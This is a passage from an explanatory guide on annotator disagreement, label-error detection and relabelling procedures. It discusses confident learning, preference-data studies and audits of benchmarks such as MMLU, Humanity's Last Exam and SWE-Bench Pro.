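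| Low | High in each round | Annotators changed their standard together | Look for a new guideline or training between rounds |

*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that can combine self-consistency and agreement with others into one reliability score for each annotator. This score is convenient for weighting labels, but it doesn't show which row of the table an annotator belongs in. It can also be high for a careless annotator. Someone who marks every response safe without reading it will be perfectly self-consistent and, if two of 100 responses are unsafe, will agree with a flawless annotator 98% of the time.

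## Working out why annotators disagree

A low kappa is a sign that annotators disagree, but it doesn't show the chatbot company what to do about it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes: annotators may make mistakes in the task, the guideline may be unclear, or annotators may hold different values. The company can address mistakes with training and checks, and it can rewrite an unclear guideline. If values differ, somebody has to decide whose view counts.

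### One split vote, three possible causes

Suppose three annotators mark the cold-remedy response safe and two mark it unsafe. Any of the three causes could produce this split.

| Cause | How the vote could have split | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | The task is to judge the chatbot's response, but two annotators judged the user's plan to combine medicines | Retrain annotators and add hidden test items |
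| Unclear guideline | The guideline forbids "dangerous advice". Three annotators considered only the advice given, while two also counted the missing warning | Rewrite the guideline to cover omissions |
| Differing values | All five knew that serious omissions count. Three thought adults can be trusted to read a packet, while two wanted to protect careless users too | Decide whose view the label should follow |

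The file would contain the same five labels in each case, so a manager could easily choose a remedy that won't help, such as more training for people who already understand the guideline or a better guideline for people who don't read it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research on managers who often treated all low agreement as annotator error. Those managers rejected large amounts of work and refused to pay for it, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from the instructions or the items.

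Harvey and colleagues also say that annotators may disagree because an item doesn't contain enough information for anyone to choose a label. For example, nobody can tell from the conversation which capsules the user has. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives another example, a slur that its targets have reclaimed. Whether a post containing the slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which annotators can't learn from a guideline. The company would have to show annotators more context or drop the item.

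Unclear guidelines and differing values are the hardest causes to separate, because clarifying a guideline can settle a question of values, as it would have in the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries. If the company added the sentence "Mark a response unsafe if it leaves out a warning that could prevent an overdose", all five annotators would probably mark the cold-remedy response unsafe. The company would have made the guideline clearer, but it would also have adopted the view of the two cautious annotators. It could instead write "Mark a response unsafe only if following it exactly would cause harm", which is just as clear and favours the other three.

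Oesterling and colleagues make the same point about a requirement that a chatbot's responses encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Making it precise means choosing somebody's understanding of those values. A manager can test a proposed clarification by asking whether a sensible person who understood both versions could still prefer the other one. If so, the people responsible for the chatbot's behaviour should make the choice and record it.

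### Causes of disagreement in preference data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the analysis Xu and colleagues rely on, provides the most detailed evidence on preference pairs. It covers two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses, while in HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response separately. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

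The team read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three team members then independently categorised 50 more pairs from each dataset, with agreement alphas of 0.68 and 0.62. The columns in the table add up to more than 100% because a disagreement could have several causes.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
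|---|---|---|
| The user's request was underspecified | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

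The team groups length, format, taste and complexity under the term "response style". Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. In one underspecified request, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One response described such a server, while the other began to act like one.

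Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotator error. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because they inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length, format or detail, so a reader could find a plausible reason even for a careless vote. The "errors" in the table are errors in the chatbots' responses, such as invented facts. No category covers annotators who clicked the wrong button or would choose differently next week, so the table can't show that such mistakes are rare. The samples are also small, so a share of 20% among 50 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%.

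The study shows that most disputed pairs contain a difference that sensible people could weigh differently. A guideline could set a preferred length for answers about necklaces, but it would serve users who wanted the longer answer less well.

### When the question changes, so do the disputed items

Annotators may also disagree because of how a project asks the question. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 items from Anthropic's early preference data in two tasks, done at different times. In one, the students scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses together, chose the better one and marked how much better it was. The same two students labelled each item in both tasks.

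Agreement was similar on the two tasks, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for comparisons. This counts against the common belief that people judge comparisons more consistently. But the students disagreed on mostly different items in each task. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' ratings were at least three points apart. The overlap between the two tasks' ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. The correlation between the amounts of disagreement in the two tasks was 0.2.

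Language models then labelled the same items. The overlap between the items the models disagreed on and those people disagreed on was below 0.07. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and newer ones might behave differently.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions, and that disagreement depends more on the task and the annotators than on the item. But nobody did the same task twice, so part of the change in which items were disputed may have come from students changing their minds between sessions, not from the format. With only two students per item, one change of mind could be enough to alter the list. Even so, a company that deletes every disputed item shouldn't assume that it has removed the inherently difficult ones, because a different form of the question might have led it to delete others.

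A project can learn more about why annotators disagree by trying a remedy on some of the disputed items. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) separated two kinds of uncertainty in ratings of word similarity and of toxic comments. If individual annotators were unsure, the item probably lacked context. If annotators were each confident but gave different ratings, they probably held different standards.

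For the 10% of items on which individuals were least sure, extra context reduced uncertainty by 21.4% for word similarity and 25.7% for toxicity. For the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines that came out of a discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2% respectively. Giving context for every item increased disagreement by about 2% and 3.5%, perhaps because it gave confident annotators more to disagree about. Matching remedies to items had modest benefits overall, and the reduction in average uncertainty was not statistically significant once the team included the items that needed no remedy.

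### Whether discussion finds the truth

Annotators who disagree can also talk to each other, which usually raises agreement a great deal. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, people chose the better of two summaries of a post. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of comparisons they had discussed.

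The team passed its shared interpretation on to hired annotators in several steps:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early annotators and then wrote instructions.
2. New annotators did paid practice comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why.
3. The team kept annotators who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
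4. Annotators continued to receive feedback and could raise difficult cases in a shared chat room, in office hours or on video calls.

On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the annotators had probably learned the researchers' standard about as well as the researchers themselves shared it. The written instructions covered little of that standard. They listed qualities such as accuracy and brevity in rough order of importance, but annotators had to learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback, so an auditor with only the instructions would not know exactly what the labels meant.

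Discussion could have produced the 95% figure by revealing mistakes or by establishing a convention. In one post, a man asked for tips for his first ever date and mentioned that he had once had a girlfriend for three years. One summary called it a "first date after 3 years in a relationship". If a researcher had missed the problem, a colleague could point to the post. But if the two disagreed about whether a summary should mention that the man was nervous, nothing in the post would show who was right. They could decide to include feelings from then on, which would raise their agreement even though neither had been wrong.

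*Argumentation in Waltz's "Emerging Structure of International Politics"* (2024) describes how two political scientists labelled the arguments in an essay of 641 sentences. They disagreed about one part of the labelling scheme 159 times, or on about 25% of the sentences, and settled every case by discussion. Most decisions favoured the person who had used the scheme for longer. Both were senior researchers in the field, so the newcomer to the scheme was probably learning its conventions more than the subject. The newcomer may also have deferred to the colleague with more practice.

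When annotators agree after discussion, a project can record what changed each person's mind to help tell whether they found the right label or only settled on a convention. If someone changed a label because they had overlooked a fact, that is good evidence that the new label is better. Going along with a colleague's preference isn't. The project can also have a second group discuss the same items separately. If the members of each group agree but the two groups choose different labels, at least one group has only settled on a convention.

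A convention is often good enough, for instance when a company mainly wants its chatbot to treat similar requests alike. But people can apply a convention consistently and still produce useless labels. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a story about researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by violence. The team worked hard to reach high agreement and succeeded, but its scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime, which few viewers would agree with.

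### Guidelines that impose a view and guidelines that invite one

A project can avoid some of this confusion by deciding at the start whether it wants annotators' own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call a guideline descriptive if it invites personal judgement and prescriptive if it requires everyone to apply one stated view. Descriptive labels suit a researcher surveying what people find hateful, while prescriptive labels suit a company that needs a model to enforce its content policy.

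An experiment tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts. Sixty annotators, randomly split into three groups of 20, each marked every post as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The group given the short definition agreed with each other no more than the group who gave their personal feelings. Both groups tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that people given only a definition fall back on their own views. Many projects give annotators only a sentence or two about what "harmful" means, so the labels neither follow a clear policy nor properly represent anyone's opinions. Anthropic's early project, which relied largely on annotators' intuitions, had a similar problem.

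Writing a detailed guideline requires knowledge of the subject and the data, and no guideline covers every case, but outsiders can read it and object to the view it imposes. People running a descriptive project have to decide whose opinions they want, and may need dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item to represent them. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected views from 641 people but could cover only 15 texts. In a descriptive project it is also hard to tell an unusual opinion from a mistake, because both look like a label that differs from the others.

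In a prescriptive project, remaining disagreement means that someone misapplied the guideline or that the guideline has a gap. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a sensible way to reduce both. Its team tried the guideline on about 50 items, answered annotators' questions and fixed the gaps before five people labelled each item. The paper argues that unclear guidelines didn't cause the remaining disagreements, because all five annotators chose different labels for only about 1% of items. This argument is weak because an unclear sentence usually has two plausible readings, not five, so it would tend to split five people three to two, as in the cold-remedy vote.

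### Learning an annotator's rules from their labels

Asking annotators why they chose a label may produce unreliable answers. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research, going back to a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson, which found that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Written explanations also take time to collect, and thousands of them are hard to compare. It is easier to have annotators record which part of the guideline they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends. This would show when two annotators relied on different parts of the guideline, but not when they read the same part differently.

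Oesterling and colleagues instead try to work out each annotator's rules from the labels alone. They call the result an annotator policy model, and they build and compare these models in four steps:

1. **Make a vocabulary.** GPT-4o listed words and phrases relevant to safety in a public dataset of chatbot conversations. The team removed near-duplicates and grouped similar terms, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts.
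2. **Mark the concepts in each text.** Software compared the meaning of each text with every concept and marked about ten as present. The concepts are meant to be factual, such as a mention of a weapon, and to leave open whether the mention is harmful.
3. **Fit a simple model to each annotator's labels.** The model predicts from the concepts whether that person will mark a text unsafe.
4. **Compare the models.** Concepts or rules that appear in one annotator's model but not another's show where the two may differ.

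The team tried two kinds of simple model. One adds up weights:

P(unsafe) = sigmoid(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)

Each c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. Each w is a weight that can't be negative, and b sets the starting point, which is normally low. In an invented example, b is −3 for two annotators, and the cold-remedy response contains the concepts "combining medicines" and "chatbot reassures the user". One annotator's weights for these concepts are 2 and 2, so the sum is 1 and the predicted chance of an "unsafe" label is 73%. The other's are 2 and 0, so the sum is −1 and the chance is 27%. Judging by these weights, the two annotators differ over the reassurance.

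The other kind is a list of rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions a drug and gives a dose, or if it mentions a weapon". A text that meets any one of the rules counts as unsafe.

The team first tested the method on five language models acting as annotators. The paper's summary reports an accuracy of over 80%, but the detailed results range from 71% to 83%, depending on the annotator, the dataset and the kind of policy model. When many texts are safe, accuracy can also look good even if the rule lists miss many of the unsafe ones. The lists caught 47% to 78% of the texts that the annotator had marked unsafe.

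Other checks were more encouraging. The team told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted models recovered this difference from the labels. The team also had GPT-4o make small edits to unsafe texts to remove the concepts that seemed to matter. On most edited texts, the policy model correctly predicted the annotator's new label. However, some edits only added a note that the text was fictional, so they didn't test the effect of removing the concept.

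### What the method found in people's labels

Oesterling and colleagues then turned to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. They used a new vocabulary that included behaviour, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". By comparing each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels, they found three patterns:

- Some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, even though the chatbot responded safely.
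- Some marked it unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

The team attributes the first pattern to a misunderstanding of the task and the other two to unclear guidelines. These explanations are reasonable, but the labels can't confirm them. An annotator might understand the task and still believe that a friendly reply to an abusive user is unsafe. The team acknowledges that its models show what annotators disagree about, but not why.

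The team also compared groups of annotators. Millennials were more likely than older annotators to object when a chatbot responded kindly to a user's claim that the Earth is flat and then changed the subject. People with a college education marked a response about tea for a cough as unsafe, while those with less education marked it as safe. For most groups, the method found some conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority didn't. The team doesn't claim that age or education caused these differences, and a rule fitted to a group can't predict an individual's judgement.

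Because weights can't be negative, nothing in a text can make the model rate it as safer. A warning about paracetamol would make the cold-remedy response safer, but the model can't represent this directly. It also doesn't normally record omissions. The team could add a concept such as "model: reassures without checking ingredients", but somebody would have to think of it first. With only 350 conversations, a rule may also fit a person's labels by chance.

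The method is probably most useful for deciding which annotators to ask and what to ask them about. If the rules suggest that six annotators object to follow-up questions, the company can show them a few such conversations and ask them to explain their labels. It can also change the conversations slightly and see whether the annotators label them differently. Both would cost far less than collecting an explanation for every item.

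### Whether to keep disagreement in the data

Researchers differ on how to handle the disagreement that remains. Xu and colleagues want datasets to preserve it, except where it comes from plain error. They argue that different labels reflect different human values, and that this variety is worth preserving whether or not it improves the model. Munir and colleagues add that existing datasets may already contain less disagreement than annotators feel, because some annotators give the answer they think the client wants.

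Keeping the individual labels also has a technical benefit, but only with a reward model that can use them. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels preferred one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Training on every individual label lowered the models' confidence even where annotators agreed, from 79% to 67% in MultiPref, and still didn't separate the divided pairs from the rest. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response did better. Given one divided pair and one agreed pair, it was about 16 percentage points more likely than a standard model to identify which was which.

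Kraus and Kroll object that keeping every label also keeps a lot of noise. They argue that clear instructions, practice rounds, short sessions and pilot studies can remove much of it. How much disagreement should remain depends on the task. Counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is a mistake. Deciding what an unclear photograph shows leaves some room for doubt. Judging whether a remark is sexist depends on people's experience and beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll would keep disagreement there and avoid trying to define every detail.

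Both sides want to remove mistakes and keep real differences of opinion. They differ mainly over how much of the disagreement in a typical dataset comes from each. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues doesn't settle this. A detailed guideline removed most of the disagreement about hateful posts, which shows that a company can get consistent labels if it wants them. But the annotators may have kept their own opinions while following the guideline, so the earlier disagreement wasn't necessarily noise.

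Stiennon and colleagues found a little evidence against strict filtering. Leaving out annotators who often disagreed with the researchers didn't improve the reward model, and including low-confidence labels worked better than omitting them. But this may only mean that imperfect labels are better than none, not that the dissenting annotators had a valid point of view.

Some researchers have tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement statistically. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to keep differences that recur within a group and remove isolated ones. The method recovered the correct answers better than traditional aggregation, but this was on synthetic data, where the researchers knew which disagreements were real. On a real project, it could mistake a thoughtful person with an unusual view for a careless one. It also needs background information that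 many datasets lack. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a test of whether a whole task behaves as if it has one shared answer or several stable individual ones, which could help a team decide whether to combine the labels at all.

A company doesn't have to resolve this dispute before it saves its data, because it can keep the individual labels and calculate a majority vote later. Sometimes it needs a single decision, as when the bank approves or refuses a loan. Xu and colleagues suggest following the courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. If the bank approved an applicant even though two of five officers thought the debts were too high, it could keep their objections on file and check later whether the applicant repaid the loan.

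## Choosing which items to relabel and deciding the new label

Suppose the chatbot company has 10,000 labelled responses and suspects that some of the labels are wrong. Rechecking every label could cost as much as labelling the responses again, so the company has to choose which labels to recheck. The table compares four common ways to choose.

| How to choose items | What it finds | What it misses |
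|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Every kind of error, roughly in proportion | Most individual errors, because it covers only a small share of the items |
| Annotator disagreement | Borderline items and careless labels | Mistakes that all the annotators share, and errors in items that only one person labelled |
| Model disagreement | Labels that don't fit the pattern in the rest of the data | Mistakes that the model shares with the annotators |
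| User complaints | Errors that hurt or annoy someone | Errors that nobody notices or minds |

Complaints can also bias the corrections. Applicants whom the bank wrongly refused may complain, but hardly anyone complains about getting a loan they shouldn't have had. If the bank rechecked labels only after complaints, nearly all its corrections would change "refuse" to "approve", even if its officers had made both kinds of mistake equally often.

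Annotators and models tend to flag different items. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the pictures people were unsure about did not match well with those that a model-based method flagged. A company that can afford both should therefore use both to choose items. It can also use influence estimates to find the labels that affect a model most, whether or not they look wrong.

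### Estimating the error rate from a random sample

Only the random audit shows how common errors are. Say experts recheck 300 randomly chosen responses and find 18 wrong labels, which is 6%. The 95% Wilson interval is about 3.8% to 9.3%. Among 10,000 labels, that means about 380 to 930 errors, including the 18 already found.

If the experts had rechecked 300 responses that a model had flagged, they might have found 150 errors. That would be a much better use of their time if the only aim were to correct labels. But the company couldn't apply the 50% error rate to the other 9,700 responses, because the model chose the 300 whose labels looked wrong.

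The company should fix the sample before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can swap out awkward items. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models cope with misleading text, ranked items by a hash based on a published number and took the top ones in each category, so other people can repeat the calculation and check the selection. Two annotators approved 149 of the 150 items. But they assumed that the source facts were correct, so their approval doesn't show how many of the test's answers are factually wrong.

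A random audit also finds only the errors that its reviewers notice. The research organisation Epoch AI had a random subsample of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* shows that the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

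Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with a sample of only 40, two errors would give a confidence interval that ends at about 17%. The earlier reviewers probably missed many errors, which is understandable when a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The two reviews may also have counted different things as errors.

### How confident learning flags labels

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method for finding labels that a model has good reason to doubt. It needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities. Here is how it would work on 1,000 of the company's responses, 900 labelled safe and 100 labelled unsafe:

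1. **Get out-of-sample predictions.** Divide the responses into, say, five parts. Train a model on four parts and have it predict the labels in the fifth, then repeat until every response has a prediction. The model never trains on the label it is checking, so it can't simply have memorised it.
2. **Set a threshold for each label.** Take all the responses labelled safe and average the probability of "safe" that the model gives them. Do the same for "unsafe". Say the averages are 90% and 60%. These become the thresholds.
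3. **Count the suspected swaps.** A response counts as probably unsafe if the model's probability of "unsafe" is at least 60%, and as probably safe if its probability of "safe" is at least 90%. If a response reaches more than one threshold, use the label with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave it out of the count.
4. **Scale up the counts.** Adjust each row of the table so that it adds up to the number of responses with that label.
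5. **Rank the suspects.** Put the responses in order of how much more probable the model finds another label than the current one, and send the top ones to people for checking.

| Current label | Probably safe | Probably unsafe | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (900) | 570 | 30 | 300 |
| Unsafe (100) | 10 | 40 | 50 |

In the first row, the method counted 600 of 900 responses, so we multiply the 30 suspected swaps by 1.5 to get 45. In the second row, it counted 50 of 100, so we double the 10 suspected swaps to get 20. The total estimate is 65 wrong labels, so the company would send the 65 most suspicious responses to its experts.

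A separate threshold for each label helps when a model is more confident about one label than another. If the model gives the cold-remedy response a 65% chance of being unsafe, the method flags the response's "safe" label, because 65% is high for "unsafe" in this data. If the model gives a response labelled "unsafe" a 70% chance of being safe, the method doesn't count it as a swap, because 70% is low for "safe".

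The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true label, not its content. This assumption fails if annotators miss some kinds of unsafe responses more often than others, such as those about shared ingredients. A model trained on their labels may learn to classify such responses as safe, and would then not flag them.

### What the method found in ten test sets

The best-known use of confident learning is in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which flagged possible label errors in ten datasets commonly used to test models on pictures, text and sound. The study had five people on Mechanical Turk check each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where it used only a sample of the flagged items. On average, people confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors. The average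 error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% for QuickDraw (quick sketches).

These rates include only errors that the method flagged, which came to about 6% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The team then had experts examine 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures, and they found problems with 16% of the labels. More than half of these problems were cases where two labels both fitted, and only 3.2% of the pictures they examined had a single better label. Since the method had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, the team raised its estimate to about 20%, but many of the labels included in that figure are not plainly wrong.

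Correcting the labels barely changed how 34 models ranked on ImageNet as a whole, but it almost reversed their order on the pictures whose labels were corrected. On those pictures, NASNet, a large model, fell from 1st to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to 1st. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the systematic mistakes in the labels. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test if the share of pictures with corrected labels rose from about 3% to 9%.

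How these pictures were selected may explain part of the reversal. The group includes only pictures for which ResNet-50's predictions cast doubt on the original label and people preferred the alternative it suggested. ResNet-50 was therefore almost certain to do badly on the original labels and well on the corrected ones, and it rose from 20th to 2nd. ResNet-18 has the same basic design and may make similar predictions.

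### How corrections can favour the model

Rechecking only the labels that differ from a model's predictions improves the data, but it also makes the data agree more with the model. Suppose 600 of the company's 10,000 labels are wrong, and the model's predictions are also wrong for 600 responses. For 200 responses, the label and the prediction are wrong in the same way. The labels and predictions therefore differ on 800 responses, and the label is wrong for 400 of these. If experts recheck all 800 without making a mistake, they correct those 400 labels but miss the 200 wrong labels that match the predictions. The labels and predictions then differ on only 400 responses.

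The data now contains 200 errors instead of 600, but the model gives the same wrong answer in all 200 cases. Its true accuracy is 94%, but it scored 92% against the old labels and scores 96% against the new ones. A second model that is also 94% accurate, but makes none of the first model's mistakes, would score only 92% against the new labels, because its correct answers on the 200 mislabelled responses that nobody rechecked would be marked wrong.

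Real experts will sometimes accept a model's wrong suggestion. If they did so for 10% of the 400 correct labels, they would add 40 errors, all matching the model's suggestions. If the company then trained a new model on these labels and used it to choose the next items to recheck, the same mistakes could remain after each round.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked the answer keys of statistics exams only for questions where at most one tested model's answer matched the key, and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam. This check would miss a wrong key if two or more models had made the same mistake.

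Using many models helps if they make different mistakes. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) looks for unusual patterns in many models' answers to each question. In the best of its nine tests, 84% of the questions it flagged for expert review had problems. This figure doesn't show how many faulty questions the method missed. The simplest way to estimate that is to have the experts also review some randomly chosen unflagged questions, without telling them which were flagged.

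### Rechecking well-known tests

Researchers have rechecked several of the tests that developers use to compare language models. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) examined MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each subject and found errors in more than 9% of the sample. The estimate for the whole test is lower, at 6.49%, because it weights each subject by its number of questions.

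The errors were unevenly spread across subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had a fault such as a wrong answer key, two correct options or missing context. The experts agreed perfectly about errors in formal logic (a kappa of 1.0), but less about those in virology (0.67) and human sexuality (0.64). For a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia, one reputable source supported the answer key and another contradicted it.

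Gema and colleagues also report large changes in rankings, but these are less reliable than the error counts. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to joint first in virology when they left out the faulty questions, but only 43 sound questions remained, and the models in fifth place got only one fewer right. In human sexuality, GPT-4's score fell from 91% on all questions to 43% on the sound ones. That could happen only if more than 80% of the questions were faulty, so the two scores probably come from different ways of running the test.

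The sharpest dispute concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which run it, describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed it, with some allowance for lucky guesses. Reviewers then judged whether each question met the guidelines, but they didn't have to verify the full solution.

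A filter that keeps only the questions models get wrong can concentrate errors. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer key, and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones, because a model's correct answer won't match a wrong key. The error rate rises from 5% to about 21%.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, used people and AI to recheck the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading according to published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The maintainers ran their own checks, and Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the whole test in *HLE-Verified*.

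| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology questions | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| Maintainers, counting any question with one dissenting expert | Biology, chemistry and health questions | 25% disputed |
| Maintainers, with several reviewers | The same questions | About 18% disputed |
| Maintainers, after two rounds of audits | Samples of 200 questions from the whole test | 15.4% disputed |
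| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | 668 kept, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

The maintainers gave three reasons why outside reviewers might wrongly reject a question. A reviewer working alone may not know the one old paper that supports the answer. Some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and are hard to find in published research. Reviewers also looked for proof that an answer was correct, but some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option.

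The first reason is convincing, and it also applies to any expert who approves a wrong answer. The second is hard to reconcile with the maintainers' description of every answer as unambiguous and easy to verify. Their procedure also gave each question's author a say in settling disputes, even though authors could win up to $5,000 and co-authorship for an accepted question. However, a conflicting paper doesn't prove an answer wrong, because the paper may be mistaken. The maintainers have since offered rewards for error reports and announced a version of the test that they will update regularly.

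Zhai and colleagues' counts aren't directly comparable with the other figures, since an uncertain question may be sound. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised test. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly linked to errors in the original questions, and they treat this as evidence that their revisions worked. But the checking process had used models' answers, so some of this agreement was built in.

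The fault may also lie in the program that marks the answers. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* gives the example of one that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) argue that human checkers can't reliably catch such problems in complex tests, and they built an AI system to look for them.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a test with 731 public programming tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the test), while experienced software engineers identified 249 (34.1%). In one task, the instructions specified one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken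 and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the test. The engineers didn't review the 445 unflagged tasks, so the real share could be higher.

### Deciding the new label

After choosing the items, the company needs a procedure for deciding the new labels, which is called adjudication. Reviewers who see the old label or a model's suggestion may just accept it. OpenAI had its engineers form their own judgement before they saw the automated analysis. The engineers called more tasks broken than the agents had, so they evidently didn't just defer to the agents. But no group of engineers saw the analysis first, so we can't tell from the audit how much the order mattered.

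The answers offered to reviewers can also influence their decisions. In the ImageNet study, crowd annotators and experts found errors in similar shares of flagged pictures (42.2% and 41.4%). But the crowd chose the model's suggested label for 24.7% of pictures, compared with 17.7% for the experts. The experts more often decided that neither the suggested label nor the old one fitted. They also spent 67 seconds on each picture, while the crowd spent five. It seems safest to ask reviewers for a label before showing any suggestions, then show them the old label in case they have overlooked something.

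A panel costs more than one senior judge, and its results depend heavily on how it counts votes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of correct labels, independently of the others. A panel of three would reject about 27% of correct labels if one objection were enough, but only about 3% if it took a majority. A similar but smaller gap appeared in Humanity's Last Exam, between 25% and 18%.

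One judge can be enough when the answer can be checked against a leaflet or a calculation. On contested questions, a single judge's standard becomes the standard for the whole dataset, as would have happened if one of the three psychiatrists had settled every score. In *HLE-Verified*, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and another expert chose between them or combined them. Zhai and colleagues didn't compare this with a simpler procedure, so it's unclear whether the extra work produced better answers.

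Voting is quick and preserves the minority's view, but the majority can outvote the only reviewer who knows the crucial paper. Discussion gives that reviewer a chance to convince the others, though people may also give in to a senior colleague. The ImageNet experts combined the two methods. At least two experts judged each picture separately, and they agreed on 77% of the pictures. The whole group then discussed the rest until it reached a consensus.

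Reviewers also need a way to say that they can't decide. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that the crowd rejected, only 1,428 had majority support for the model's suggested replacement. For the others, a majority thought both labels fitted or neither did, or there was no majority. Forcing a choice would have introduced new doubtful labels. *HLE-Verified* keeps its 689 uncertain questions in a separate group and notes what kind of specialist could resolve each one. Deleting them would have skewed the test towards subjects where answers are easy to check, because the team mostly limited its repairs to mathematics, computing and the natural sciences.

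### What to log

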